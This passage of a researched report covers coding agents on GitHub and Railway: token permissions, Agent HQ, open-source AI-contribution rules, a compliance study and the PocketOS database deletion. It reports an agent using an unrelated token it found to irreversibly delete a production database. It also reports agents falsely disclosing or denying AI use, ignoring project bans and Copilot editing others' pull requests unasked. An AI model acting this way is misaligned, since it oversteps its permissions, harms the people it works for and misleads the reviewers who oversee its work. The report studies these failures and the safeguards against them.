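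The October release also made it easier to adopt expiring tokens. GitHub Apps issue eight-hour user tokens by default, but developers could choose tokens that never expire. Switching every user back to expiring tokens at once might break older copies of an app that cannot refresh them. An app can now request an expiring token when a user signs in, so its developer can move users over gradually. *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs* (Smith, 2026) presents the whole release as a way to limit automated jobs to the access they need. Ten days later, GitHub (2026) let customers install GitHub Apps on a whole enterprise, which removed another reason to keep classic tokens.

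According to oaoage's *GitHub* (2026), a Japanese news report, GitHub announced on 4 December that any GitHub App or OAuth app registered from 5 January 2027 can issue only expiring user tokens. In August, the maker of a new OAuth app, including an agent maker, could still turn expiry off if its software was not ready, but the new rule removes that option. Tokens that apps issued earlier are unaffected, so a thief who has a permanent one can keep using it until someone revokes it. The rule also doesn't cover personal tokens, so a developer can still give her agent a classic token with no expiry date.

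### Claude and Codex inside GitHub

GitHub runs other companies' agents alongside Copilot through Agent HQ, and the developer does not need to create a token. On 4 February, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to customers on the Copilot Pro+ and Enterprise plans. Three weeks later, GitHub (2026) extended the preview to the Business and Pro plans. The developer can assign the like-button task to Claude just as she would to Copilot. GitHub's *Pick your agent* said the company was also working with Google, Cognition and xAI to bring in their agents.

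GitHub says Claude and Codex have the same security protections and limitations in Agent HQ as Copilot's cloud agent. Customers pay for them through their Copilot subscriptions and don't need an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. In the February preview, each session used one "premium request", the unit GitHub then used to ration Copilot. By June, GitHub was charging in AI credits, based on the model and the amount of text it processed, plus the time on GitHub's machines.

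| | Copilot cloud agent | Claude or Codex in Agent HQ | Agent that connects from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One branch of one repository | The same limits | Whatever its token or app permits |
| Billing | AI credits and machine time, paid to GitHub | The same | Usually a separate payment to the agent maker |
| Default availability | On, unless an administrator disables it | Off, until an administrator or individual subscriber enables it | None, until someone grants a token or installs an app |
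| Administrators' controls | Copilot policies and audit log | A policy for each agent, and the audit log | Token restrictions, app approvals and choice of repositories |

The clearest inequality inside Agent HQ is in the default settings. The personal guide theomonfort confirms that Claude and Codex are off by default and that an enterprise can block them for all its organisations. In June, GitHub still classed them as a preview. If they were still in preview on 22 October, when GitHub turned on unconfigured features that were not in preview, Copilot's agent was turned on while Claude and Codex stayed off.

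Customers may well want to decide for themselves whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's agent works on their code, and GitHub applied the rule about previews to its own features too. But GitHub also decides when a product leaves preview, so this seemingly neutral rule would favour Copilot if GitHub kept rival agents in preview for years.

GitHub also decides which models the outside agents may use. Its June list for the Claude agent had five of Anthropic's models and an automatic option that lets Copilot choose. A customer who wants a model not on the list has to use Claude some other way.

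Administrators may find outside agents harder to spot than other apps. When someone enables Claude, GitHub installs a GitHub App for it but leaves the app out of the account's list of installations, although its actions appear in the audit log. The policies for Claude and Codex also do not cover agents that run locally in Visual Studio Code, so disabling Claude on GitHub does not remove it from developers' laptops.

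In late October GitHub opened a preview that extends its billing and policies to some agents that run elsewhere (GitHub, 2026). An outside service built with Copilot's software kit can send requests on an organisation's account without an employee's credentials. GitHub bills the organisation and applies its budgets and model policies, and an owner can revoke the service's access. This simplifies administration, but only if the agent's maker builds on Copilot.

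### Microsoft's interest in the choice of agent

Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so it gains when GitHub's customers choose Copilot over another company's agent. But it can also benefit from offering some rival agents on GitHub. TechRadar's *GitHub integrates Claude and Codex AI coding agents directly into GitHub* interprets Agent HQ as an attempt to attract and keep users who want more flexibility. A customer who picks Claude through Agent HQ still pays GitHub. A customer who runs Claude Code under an Anthropic subscription pays GitHub only for hosting, so GitHub's conflict of interest is probably stronger for agents that customers buy elsewhere.

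Some users had complained about Copilot's place on GitHub well before Agent HQ. In September 2025, Slashdot carried a report that GitHub had left two user questions unanswered despite many comments critical of Copilot. Andi McClure, the developer who asked one of them, objected to seeing "(effectively) ads for this project I will never touch".

In March 2026, a colleague of the developer Zach Manson asked Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot fixed it but also added a line, with a link, recommending that readers start Copilot tasks from Raycast, a search tool for Mac and Windows. heise's *Advertisement or tip?* reports that a search found the same line in about 11,000 pull requests. The news site Neowin counted 1.5 million pull requests with similar tips, which promoted using Copilot from Slack, Microsoft Teams and several code editors. According to TechSpot, Manson was most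 troubled that Copilot had changed another person's text without consent.

GitHub removed the tips, but its staff explained them in different ways. Tim Rogers, who worked on the agent, wrote that GitHub had put tips in Copilot's pull requests to teach developers new ways to use the agent, and that this was "the wrong judgement call". Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, wrote on X that the tips had been acceptable in pull requests that Copilot created, but became "icky" once Copilot added them to any pull request it touched. In his formal statement, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026), he said that GitHub had no plans for advertisements and blamed a "programming logic issue". Windows Latest (2026) reported that Raycast denied any advertising deal.

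These accounts are compatible if GitHub wrote the tips deliberately and a fault spread them to other people's pull requests. The fault would explain where some of the tips appeared, but not why GitHub chose to put promotional text in pull requests, which its customers use to review code.

The episode is weaker evidence that GitHub misused its position as code host. Neowin also found the Raycast tip on GitLab, a rival host that Microsoft does not own, so Copilot could insert it without any special privilege on GitHub. Other agents also promote themselves. The Pragmatic Engineer points out that Claude Code and Copilot add their names to commits, which it calls free advertising, while Codex deliberately does not. Reviewers can at least see from a name on a commit which agent helped write the code, but they could learn nothing about the change from the Raycast tip.

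Five days before Manson's complaint, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train its models on the inputs, outputs, code snippets and surrounding context of people on Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opted out. Business and Enterprise customers were exempt. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* adds that the data includes file names, repository structure and user feedback, and that people who had already opted out remained opted out.

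Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, argued that data from real work improves the models. In earlier tests with data from Microsoft's employees, users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions. In ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*, he also promised more secure code and better bug detection. These benefits are plausible and would also reach people who opt out. But individual users must opt out to avoid supplying the data, while businesses are excluded by default.

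GitHub may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. This protects users, who might not want several AI companies to have their code. It also gives Microsoft data for improving Copilot that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot get from GitHub, although both can use data from their own products' users where their terms allow it.

Some employers responded with their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for the university's code only through licences the university manages. Staff may use a personal plan on that code only if they have turned off training and obtained written approval in advance.

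### The safety case for owning both

GitHub argues that running agents on its own platform gives customers one place to manage access, read audit logs and measure use. Running them there also improves security. If the recipe developer assigns her bug to an agent in Agent HQ, she has no token to leak and the agent can write to only one branch, whereas giving a classic token to an agent on her laptop exposes 40 repositories.

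However, most of this benefit comes from GitHub's control of the code host, not from Microsoft's ownership of Copilot. Anthropic is a separate company, and its agent works under the same limits when GitHub runs it. Selling Copilot may have given GitHub a reason to build those limits sooner, since a serious accident would have damaged its own product. Now that the limits exist, GitHub could offer a token restricted to one branch to agents that run elsewhere. Customers would get more of Agent HQ's protection without buying the agent through GitHub.

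## Open-source projects' rules on AI contributions and their dependence on GitHub

An open-source project publishes its code for anyone to use and change. Unlike the recipe company, which can decide which agents its staff use, the project has no such authority over its contributors, because most of them are strangers who choose their own tools. Suppose the recipe site displays its photos with an open-source library, and the developer finds a bug in the library. Her agent can write a fix and open a pull request within minutes. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, then has to work out whether the fix is correct, whether the project wants it and who will look after the new code.

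### The cost of review

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) sums up the problem: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." The title refers to Usenet, an early discussion network whose regulars had to teach its customs to new university students every September, until home internet access brought newcomers all year.

The number of pull requests merged on GitHub each month rose from about 25 million in January 2023 to more than 90 million by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026)).

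Maintainers struggle with the volume partly because bad work is hard to spot. Tidy code with tests and a clear description used to suggest care. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes maintainers of the security tool Metasploit, who received neatly formatted code that "did nothing it said it did". If the contributor doesn't understand the code, they can only pass the maintainer's comments back to the agent. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, which checks code for errors, call this "babysitting someone's Claude instance".

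Project insiders also add to reviewers' workload. A member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, submitted 19,000 lines of code generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers then signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for security reports after a surge of AI-generated ones that each took hours to check.

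Maintainers use the word "slop" for low-quality work that people produce in bulk with AI. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had called slop. Projects merged less than 1% of them and closed 97.8%, typically within a day. Because the sample includes only pull requests that maintainers had already labelled slop, these figures don't show how much AI-written code is bad. Two repositories supplied about 42% of the sample, according to Pipeline Mag's AI-generated article *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026).

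Other evidence is more favourable to AI. According to GitHub data from September, cited by Pipeline Mag, developers merged about 90% of pull requests involving agents within two weeks, compared with 86% of other pull requests. Many of the agent pull requests probably came from teams using agents on their own code, where reviewer and contributor are colleagues. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said in April that AI-assisted security reports had become "really good".

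### Bans, disclosure and vouching

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) searched 1,000 of the most popular active GitHub repositories and found 118 with rules on contributors' use of AI. Sixty welcome AI-assisted work, 32 permit it without encouraging it, and 26 discourage or forbid it. Sixty policies require contributors to disclose AI use, and 88 require a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the code and takes responsibility for it.

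Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning behind such rules in 67 projects, using the policies in force in February 2026. They began with the 800 repositories that had the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), found 37 with explicit AI rules, and followed links from those to 30 more. Forty projects accept AI work on special conditions, 14 prohibit it, and 13 hold all contributions to the same standard, whether or not AI was used. Of the projects that set conditions, 43% also exclude some AI work, such as pull requests written entirely by an agent. Both studies cover well-known projects, which may be more likely than small ones to have written rules.

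Some projects ban AI-generated code because of copyright concerns. QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, declines it because the law on who owns it is unsettled. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes such code to be "tainted" and requires written approval before anyone adds it. Other bans are meant to save maintainers' time. Immich, a photo-storage project, asks people not to submit generated pull requests because they need so much discussion. With a ban, maintainers don't have to argue over each submission, but it also excludes good work, and they cannot reliably tell who has broken it.

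Disclosure rules help reviewers decide how closely to check a contribution. Ghostty, a terminal program, asks contributors which AI tool they used and how much of the work it did. Hora and Robbes found that many policies are vaguer and ask for disclosure only when AI use was "significant" or "meaningful". Contributors also have a reason not to disclose AI use, because doing so invites extra scrutiny. In the study of slop, contributors disclosed AI use in only 13.9% of the pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

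Rules on human responsibility don't depend on detecting AI. CloudNativePG, which manages databases, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer" to a reviewer's question. A maintainer can check compliance by asking the contributor to explain the code, but this takes time, and the contributor can paste the question into the agent.

Vouching systems screen people instead of code. In Vouch, an experimental project by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, a trusted maintainer has to endorse newcomers before they can take part. Projects can also rely on each other's endorsements. Contributors to Django, a framework for building websites, debated a similar allowlist in *Limiting PR creation to "verified" contributors/collaborators*. One proposed starting the list with everyone who had already contributed, so that only newcomers would face an extra step. That step would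 slow down the recipe developer, who has one useful fix and knows nobody at the library.

### Whether agents obey the rules

Projects usually put their rules in repository files such as CONTRIBUTING.md and expect contributors to look for them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, July 2026), by the same team as the study of 67 projects, tested whether agents do so, using 106 issues from 49 repositories that had rules on AI. The issues were simple bugs that the projects had already fixed, and the researchers removed the later history so that the agents could not look up the answer.

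Each issue tested one of four rules:

- **Refuse:** the project bans AI contributions, so the agent should decline and give that reason.
- **Disclose:** the agent should state truthfully that AI did the work.
- **Verify:** the agent should run the checks the project requires.
- **Hand off:** the agent should leave a certain step, such as opening the pull request, to a person.

The researchers tested four agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex with GPT-5.5, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. In the unaided condition, the agent received the repository as a contributor would find it. In the reminder condition, the researchers added a sentence to AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that agents load when they start, stating that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's AI policy. In the quotation condition, they copied the exact rule into that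 file. In the feedback condition, an agent that had failed an unaided run received a single message identifying the rule it had broken and asking it to correct its submission.

A program checked what it could observe directly, such as crashes. A language model judged the rest against written criteria and had to cite evidence from the run. Failing to fix the bug did not by itself count as refusing.

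Agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 (3.5%) of the 347 valid unaided runs where the rule was not already in a file that agents load automatically. In 242 of the 248 violations in the unaided condition, the agent never opened the policy file. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent complied. The feedback rows include runs in which the agent had complied without help.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
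|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Quotation | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quotation | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verify | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
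| | Quotation | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Hand off | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Disclosure and verification add a step to finished work, and the agents usually took that step once someone pointed out it was missing. Quoting the rule in advance improved disclosure for three of the four agents but had almost no effect on verification. Before feedback, whether an agent ran the checks seems to have depended on its default behavior rather than the project's rules.

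Some of the disclosures were false. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes signed their work as Claude. In other runs, an agent ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI, which would have left a maintainer who relied on the box worse off than having no box.

The other two rules require the agent to give up its work or stop partway, and unaided agents never did either. Even when told that the project banned AI contributions and asked to withdraw, GPT-5.5 kept its work in all 30 cases. Sonnet 4.6 withdrew most often, in 7 of 30 cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping, but they have not tested this.

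They also argue that stronger models resist withdrawing more, but their data barely support this. GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of 30 cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 was also the only agent that refused after reading the ban in advance.

The samples are small. A true refusal rate as high as 11.6% could produce no refusals in 30 runs, and the results on handing off come from only nine or ten runs per agent. The agents prepared their pull requests in a sandbox and never submitted them. Outside the experiment, the recipe developer could keep a fix in her own copy of the library without breaking the library's ban, so an agent that writes the fix hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. It should, however, tell her about the ban before she submits the code.

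A project can act on some of these results by itself, by moving its disclosure and testing rules into AGENTS.md and having a bot reply when a step is missing. For bans and human approval, Yang and colleagues recommend controls outside the agent, such as a required review or a bot that closes AI-written pull requests. These controls depend on the code host. GitHub can stop someone from opening a pull request, but a project's own bot can act only after the request arrives, and only if it can detect that an agent wrote the request. The tldraw project, which develops a drawing tool, automatically closes all outside pull requests and calls this "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions".

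### GitHub's settings for limiting contributions

In May 2025 the developer Andi McClure had asked GitHub for a more selective option that would let projects block issues and pull requests made with Copilot. The request quickly drew more than 500 votes, as Gooding (2025) reported in *Open Source Maintainers Demand Ability to Block Copilot-Generated Issues and PRs*. It was still unresolved in September, according to TechRadar's *Angry GitHub users want to ditch Copilot features "forced" upon them*.

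The settings GitHub released in 2026 restrict people regardless of the tools they use. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two of them in February. A maintainer can turn off pull requests, which also hides existing ones, or allow only people with write access to open them, while everyone else can still read and comment.

The cap on open pull requests that followed in June is less drastic. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that a contributor who reaches the limit must close or merge one pull request before opening another. Drafts don't count, but pull requests from Copilot and other agents count toward the user's limit. Maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them write access.

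Later that month GitHub let projects restrict who can file issues, including through Copilot (GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026)). In August it let organisations set the pull request cap for all their repositories at once (GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026)). Pipeline Mag reports that since 28 October projects have also been able to automatically exempt contributors whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough work merged into the project.

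GitHub's announcement quotes maintainers who like the cap. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an agent project, said it had made his team want to review pull requests again. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports some objections to the February settings. One commenter called them "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) because they would shut out new members. The commenter wanted GitHub to detect agents' pull requests and let projects block only those. Others replied that maintainers have always been free to refuse contributions.

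All these limits are off by default, and volunteers may not know they exist. On 20 August, Linda Karlovská told the other maintainers of GRASS, a mapping program, that she had just found out about the cap on open pull requests per user, two months after its release. Choinière (2026) replied in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* that the cap could be set anywhere from 1 to 1,000. He left the list of exempt people empty so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account.

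Several gaps remained after the June release. A cap in one repository doesn't stop a person from sending one pull request to each of several hundred projects. GitHub said it was exploring controls across repositories. In February, it had also said it was considering requiring every pull request to link to an issue. But two-thirds of the pull requests in the slop study already linked to one, so this rule would catch fewer of them than maintainers might hope.

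None of the settings treats an agent's pull request differently from a person's. heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* criticised GitHub for not clearly naming AI as the problem. GitHub can reliably label the work of agents it runs itself, as it does with Copilot's commits. But an agent that uses the recipe developer's personal token acts as her, so its pull request may look like her own work. A filter for labelled agents would therefore miss many pull requests from other agents, and contributors could avoid it by switching to an agent that leaves no label.

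### Provenance records and machine-readable rules

Provenance records would document where code came from. Agent Trace, a draft specification from the code-editor company Cursor, lets tools record which files or lines AI wrote and link them to the conversation that produced them. The library's maintainer could then see, without asking, that an agent wrote the developer's fix. But the record exists only if the developer's tool creates it and she leaves it in place, and the linked conversation might contain private information.

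Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) audited 50 GitHub repositories and found that none had a single, coordinated set of rules on the risk of a change, the evidence it needs, and who must confirm and review it. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, they propose an Agent Governance Manifest to standardise these rules in a form that both people and agents can read.

The prototype classifies a change to documentation as low risk, a change to the main program as high risk, and a change to login code as critical. If the library used the manifest, the developer's agent would identify its fix as high risk and prepare a report with the test results and known limitations. The developer would check and confirm the report before submitting it. A tool on the maintainer's side would list anything missing before the maintainer began to read.

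Fifteen participants tested the system as reviewers. They identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest's materials, compared with 15 of 37 with ordinary materials. But the manifest's materials included a summary of the risk, so participants may only have had to find the answer in that summary. The result shows that reviewers can read the reports, but not that they catch more bugs. Another 15 people prepared reports for 45 tasks, and 41 of those reports passed a strict format check.

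Maintainers would have to write and update the manifest, and a newcomer with a small fix would have more forms to complete. Agents can fill in forms easily, but some of their answers would probably be wrong, given the false disclosures in the compliance experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the manifest cannot stop fabricated declarations. Projects that need stronger guarantees would have to add signed records, identity checks or controls on the platform.

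Without reliable labels, some maintainers judge contributions by appearance. Pipeline Mag reports that maintainers and bots closed 171 of the pull requests in the slop study, giving no reason except that they looked like AI work, and another 94 because of the author's profile. One project's bot flags new accounts and people who copy many repositories within a day. Nobody knows how many of these authors wrote the code themselves, and those who did have no easy way to prove it. Raskin and colleagues concede that the slop label may also cover weak contributions from inexperienced people.

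Pipeline Mag suggests relying on defects that anyone can check, such as code that fails to build (42 closures) or duplicates other work (76). This is fairer to newcomers, but finding and stating such defects would take up the time that overworked maintainers are trying to save. The automatic exemptions GitHub added in October save time by relying on account age and past contributions, which newcomers lack. They are milder than closing a pull request on suspicion, since new contributors can still submit work up to the cap.

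### GitHub's interest in agents and maintainers

GitHub needs maintainers because their projects bring developers to its site. It calls itself "the home of open source" and accepts a responsibility to help maintainers manage incoming contributions. Maintainers who are unhappy enough can leave. The maintainers of Zig, a programming language that bans AI contributions, complained that GitHub's Copilot tool for writing issues turned simple bug reports into long ones with "added false information". They moved to Codeberg, another code host, expecting fewer violations of their ban away from GitHub's heavy promotion of AI. But moving also means asking contributors to adopt a new site, which gives other projects a reason to stay and tolerate the problem.

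GitHub also earns money when people use agents. On 28 October, the day it released the new exemptions, it launched Copilot Fusion (Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*). GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* notes that most maintainers want to turn pull requests off when agents fill the queue, and recommends Tindle's alternative, written instructions and checks for agents. The advice may well be sound, but following it also keeps projects open to the agents GitHub sells.

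GitHub's defaults also favour agents. In October it switched on Copilot features for business customers who had never configured them, while maintainers still have to find and enable the limits on contributions. GitHub says it made the limits optional because they can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors. That is a good reason not to impose a cap on every project, but it doesn't explain why maintainers have no setting to refuse only Copilot's work, when Copilot is the agent GitHub can identify most easily.

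Such a switch would probably push some contributors toward agents that are harder to identify, which would reduce GitHub's sales and leave maintainers with less information about the contributions they receive. An outsider cannot tell which of these concerns matters more to GitHub. The limits GitHub did build also apply to Copilot, whose pull requests count toward the cap and whose users cannot file issues where a project has restricted them. But maintainers waited nine months after McClure's request for the first of those limits, and they still cannot block Copilot's pull requests without also blocking people's.

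## The PocketOS deletion and Railway's new rules

An agent that manages servers can do damage that is harder to reverse than a bad pull request, which takes only a maintainer's time to close. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS kept the database on Railway, a cloud platform that runs customers' applications and stores their data. Within days, Railway changed how it handles any program's request to delete stored data.

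### From a credential error to a missing database

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential error. It tried to fix the error by deleting a volume, the disk space where Railway keeps an application's data.

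The agent needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove the company's web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, and Railway deleted the volume of the production environment, the live system that customers use. This also deleted the backups stored with that volume. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

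When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared a volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain itself writes a plausible account after the fact.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding them from payment records, calendars and emails. News reports often mention 30 hours of chaos, which is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then, PocketOS was running again on the old backup, but Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

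The missing data came back on Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. That figure excludes the wait before they connected. Crane says he publicly alerted Cooper within 10 minutes of the deletion.

Railway confirmed in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The nine-second figure, the age of the backup and the agent's explanation come from Crane's account. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic for its article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

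### Why the deletion was immediate

Users who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard already had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Abdelwahab's earlier engineering post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains the steps. The dashboard first adds the deletion to a batch of changes for the user to review. When the user applies the batch, Railway checks that they are an administrator and requires two-factor authentication if they have set it up. Railway then schedules the deletion and emails the administrators. If one of them cancels within 48 hours, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data.

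The scheduling code delays a volume's deletion only if it has a request for a delay, the user's identity and the batch the change belongs to. Otherwise, it deletes the volume immediately. The agent called `volumeDelete`, a command in Railway's application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to the platform directly. Such a call does not go through the dashboard's batch, which probably explains why the deletion was not delayed.

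Cooper described the command as a "legacy endpoint" without the delay logic, but Railway's staff knew how it behaved. On 13 April, a customer lost production data by running the same command on the wrong one of two volumes, as antjanlaban (2026) recounts in *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately" and quoted the documentation. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the command would permanently delete the volume and all its data.

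Eleven days later, Cooper's first response to Crane was that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". The customer in the earlier case said it was a human mistake, which is good evidence that the rule was dangerous whether a person or an agent made the request.

### The missing scopes

Crane complained that Railway had no way to limit what a token could do. He wrote that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited power. He also wrote that nothing had warned him a token for managing domains could delete databases. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed. The PocketOS token was an account token, the broadest type, and he conceded that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

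| Credential | What it reaches | Could it have deleted PocketOS's volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace (a team's shared account) | Yes, and the agent used one |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if it covered PocketOS's workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Not if it covered only staging, but probably if it covered production |
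| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects a user selects for an outside app | Depends on the level of access the user granted |

Each man is partly right. Contrary to what Crane wrote, Railway's tokens could be limited to certain projects or environments, but they couldn't be limited to certain actions. Suppose the recipe company hosts its site on Railway and wants a token that can only change the site's domain. The domain belongs to the live site, so even the narrowest suitable token, a project token, has to cover production. Railway's *Public API* lists no way to let that token edit domains without also letting it delete volumes. Even with perfect care, Crane probably couldn't have protected this database, though he could have protected his other projects.

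Railway's OAuth option comes closer. In August, the company described viewer, member and admin permissions, with tokens that expire after an hour. But Railway designed OAuth for apps that act for other people, so a developer who wants to run a short script for herself would have to register an app first. A forum reply to mariocodesforfun, who had asked about read-only access, suggested inviting a second user with a limited role and creating a token from that account, because tokens inherit their owner's access. Another customer in the thread still wanted a proper read-only token for "a little more peace of mind" when using AI agents.

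*RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* independently supports Abdelwahab's admission that the choice was unclear. In it, jjao, a paying customer, had been using a workspace token without knowing that the type existed. Following advice to switch to an account token solved the problem, because the workspace token could not reach what jjao needed. A developer who has had this problem has a reason to choose the broadest token next time.

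### PocketOS's own practices

Many readers blamed PocketOS. One Tom's Hardware commenter asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete volumes, and another asked why it was working near production at all. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the loss on a decision to give an agent access to production code. Crane said nobody made that decision, because the agent was working in staging and found the token by itself. But leaving a powerful token in a file that the agent could read had the same effect. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user wrote that anyone without a production key "in a random file" should be fine.

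Crane accepted part of this. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him as saying that keeping a production key on a company computer was PocketOS's mistake. He compared Railway and Cursor to a carmaker that charges for airbags it never installed, and argued that a driver who may have caused the crash is still entitled to the airbags.

The comparison works less well for the backups. Railway stored them with the volume, and Crane reasonably objects to calling that a backup. But he also quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", though he considers the warning buried. Even so, a company that holds other businesses' reservations should keep a recent copy somewhere else, and PocketOS's copy was three months old. With a copy from the night before, it would have lost only a day of bookings.

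These failings don't excuse Railway, because a platform with many thousands of customers can expect some of them to leave tokens unsecured. PocketOS could fix its own practices, but that wouldn't protect Railway's other customers.

### Rerunning the incident

By 28 April, Railway had applied the dashboard's 48-hour rule to the API and had also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. Railway (2026) explained why in its changelog on 1 May: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Abdelwahab also promised to make the choice of token clearer, and Railway has since released other controls, which would have affected the PocketOS deletion in very different ways.

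| Change | What it would have prevented | What it would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay on API deletions | Permanent loss of the volume and its backups | The interruption, until an administrator restored the volume |
| Clearer choice of token | Perhaps the use of an account token | Deletion with a project token for production |
| Guardrails, Railway's policies for whole workspaces | Nothing in this case | The deletion, which no policy covers |
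| Sandboxes, separate machines for agents | The agent's discovery of the token, unless someone had copied it there | Deletion by an agent on a developer's own computer |
| Confirmation by text message or email, as Crane proposed (not adopted) | The deletion, unless a person approved it | A mistaken approval |

Under the new rule, the agent's request on Friday afternoon would have started a countdown to the volume's deletion. PocketOS's database would probably still have gone offline, since a volume awaiting deletion is effectively frozen, as Railway's support bot explained in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. Railway would have emailed a restoration link to the workspace's administrators. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so he could have restored his data that afternoon, but a company that didn't notice until Monday morning would have been too late.

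Customers' reports from August show that the 48-hour delay applies to programs as well as people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported trying five times to delete an unused volume, through the API and Railway's command-line tool, only to find it still there. Railway had queued the deletion, but its success message did not mention the delay. A reply to alfer-svg's *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) said that nobody, including Railway's staff, can shorten the wait. This is inconvenient for someone who urgently needs to erase private data, but it also means that an agent cannot persuade staff to waive the delay or find a setting that removes it.

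The rule protects volumes only from deletion. Railway also lets customers wipe a volume, which empties it without removing it, and Railway's *Backups* still warned in December that wiping destroys the backups. A forum reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, said that the grace period for deleted volumes does not cover wiped ones. An agent could also erase the records inside the database without deleting or wiping the volume. Railway would see only ordinary database traffic, and the 48-hour rule would not apply.

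Cooper called Railway's Guardrails product "very topical" after the incident, but none of its three policies concerns deletion. Railway had announced Guardrails three weeks earlier, in *Changelog #0284* (2026), with two policies that restricted public web addresses and public network connections. By July, according to Railway's *Guardrails*, there was a third, which limits where deployed code can come from. Railway offers Guardrails only to customers who commit to a certain level of spending.

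### Instructions to the agent

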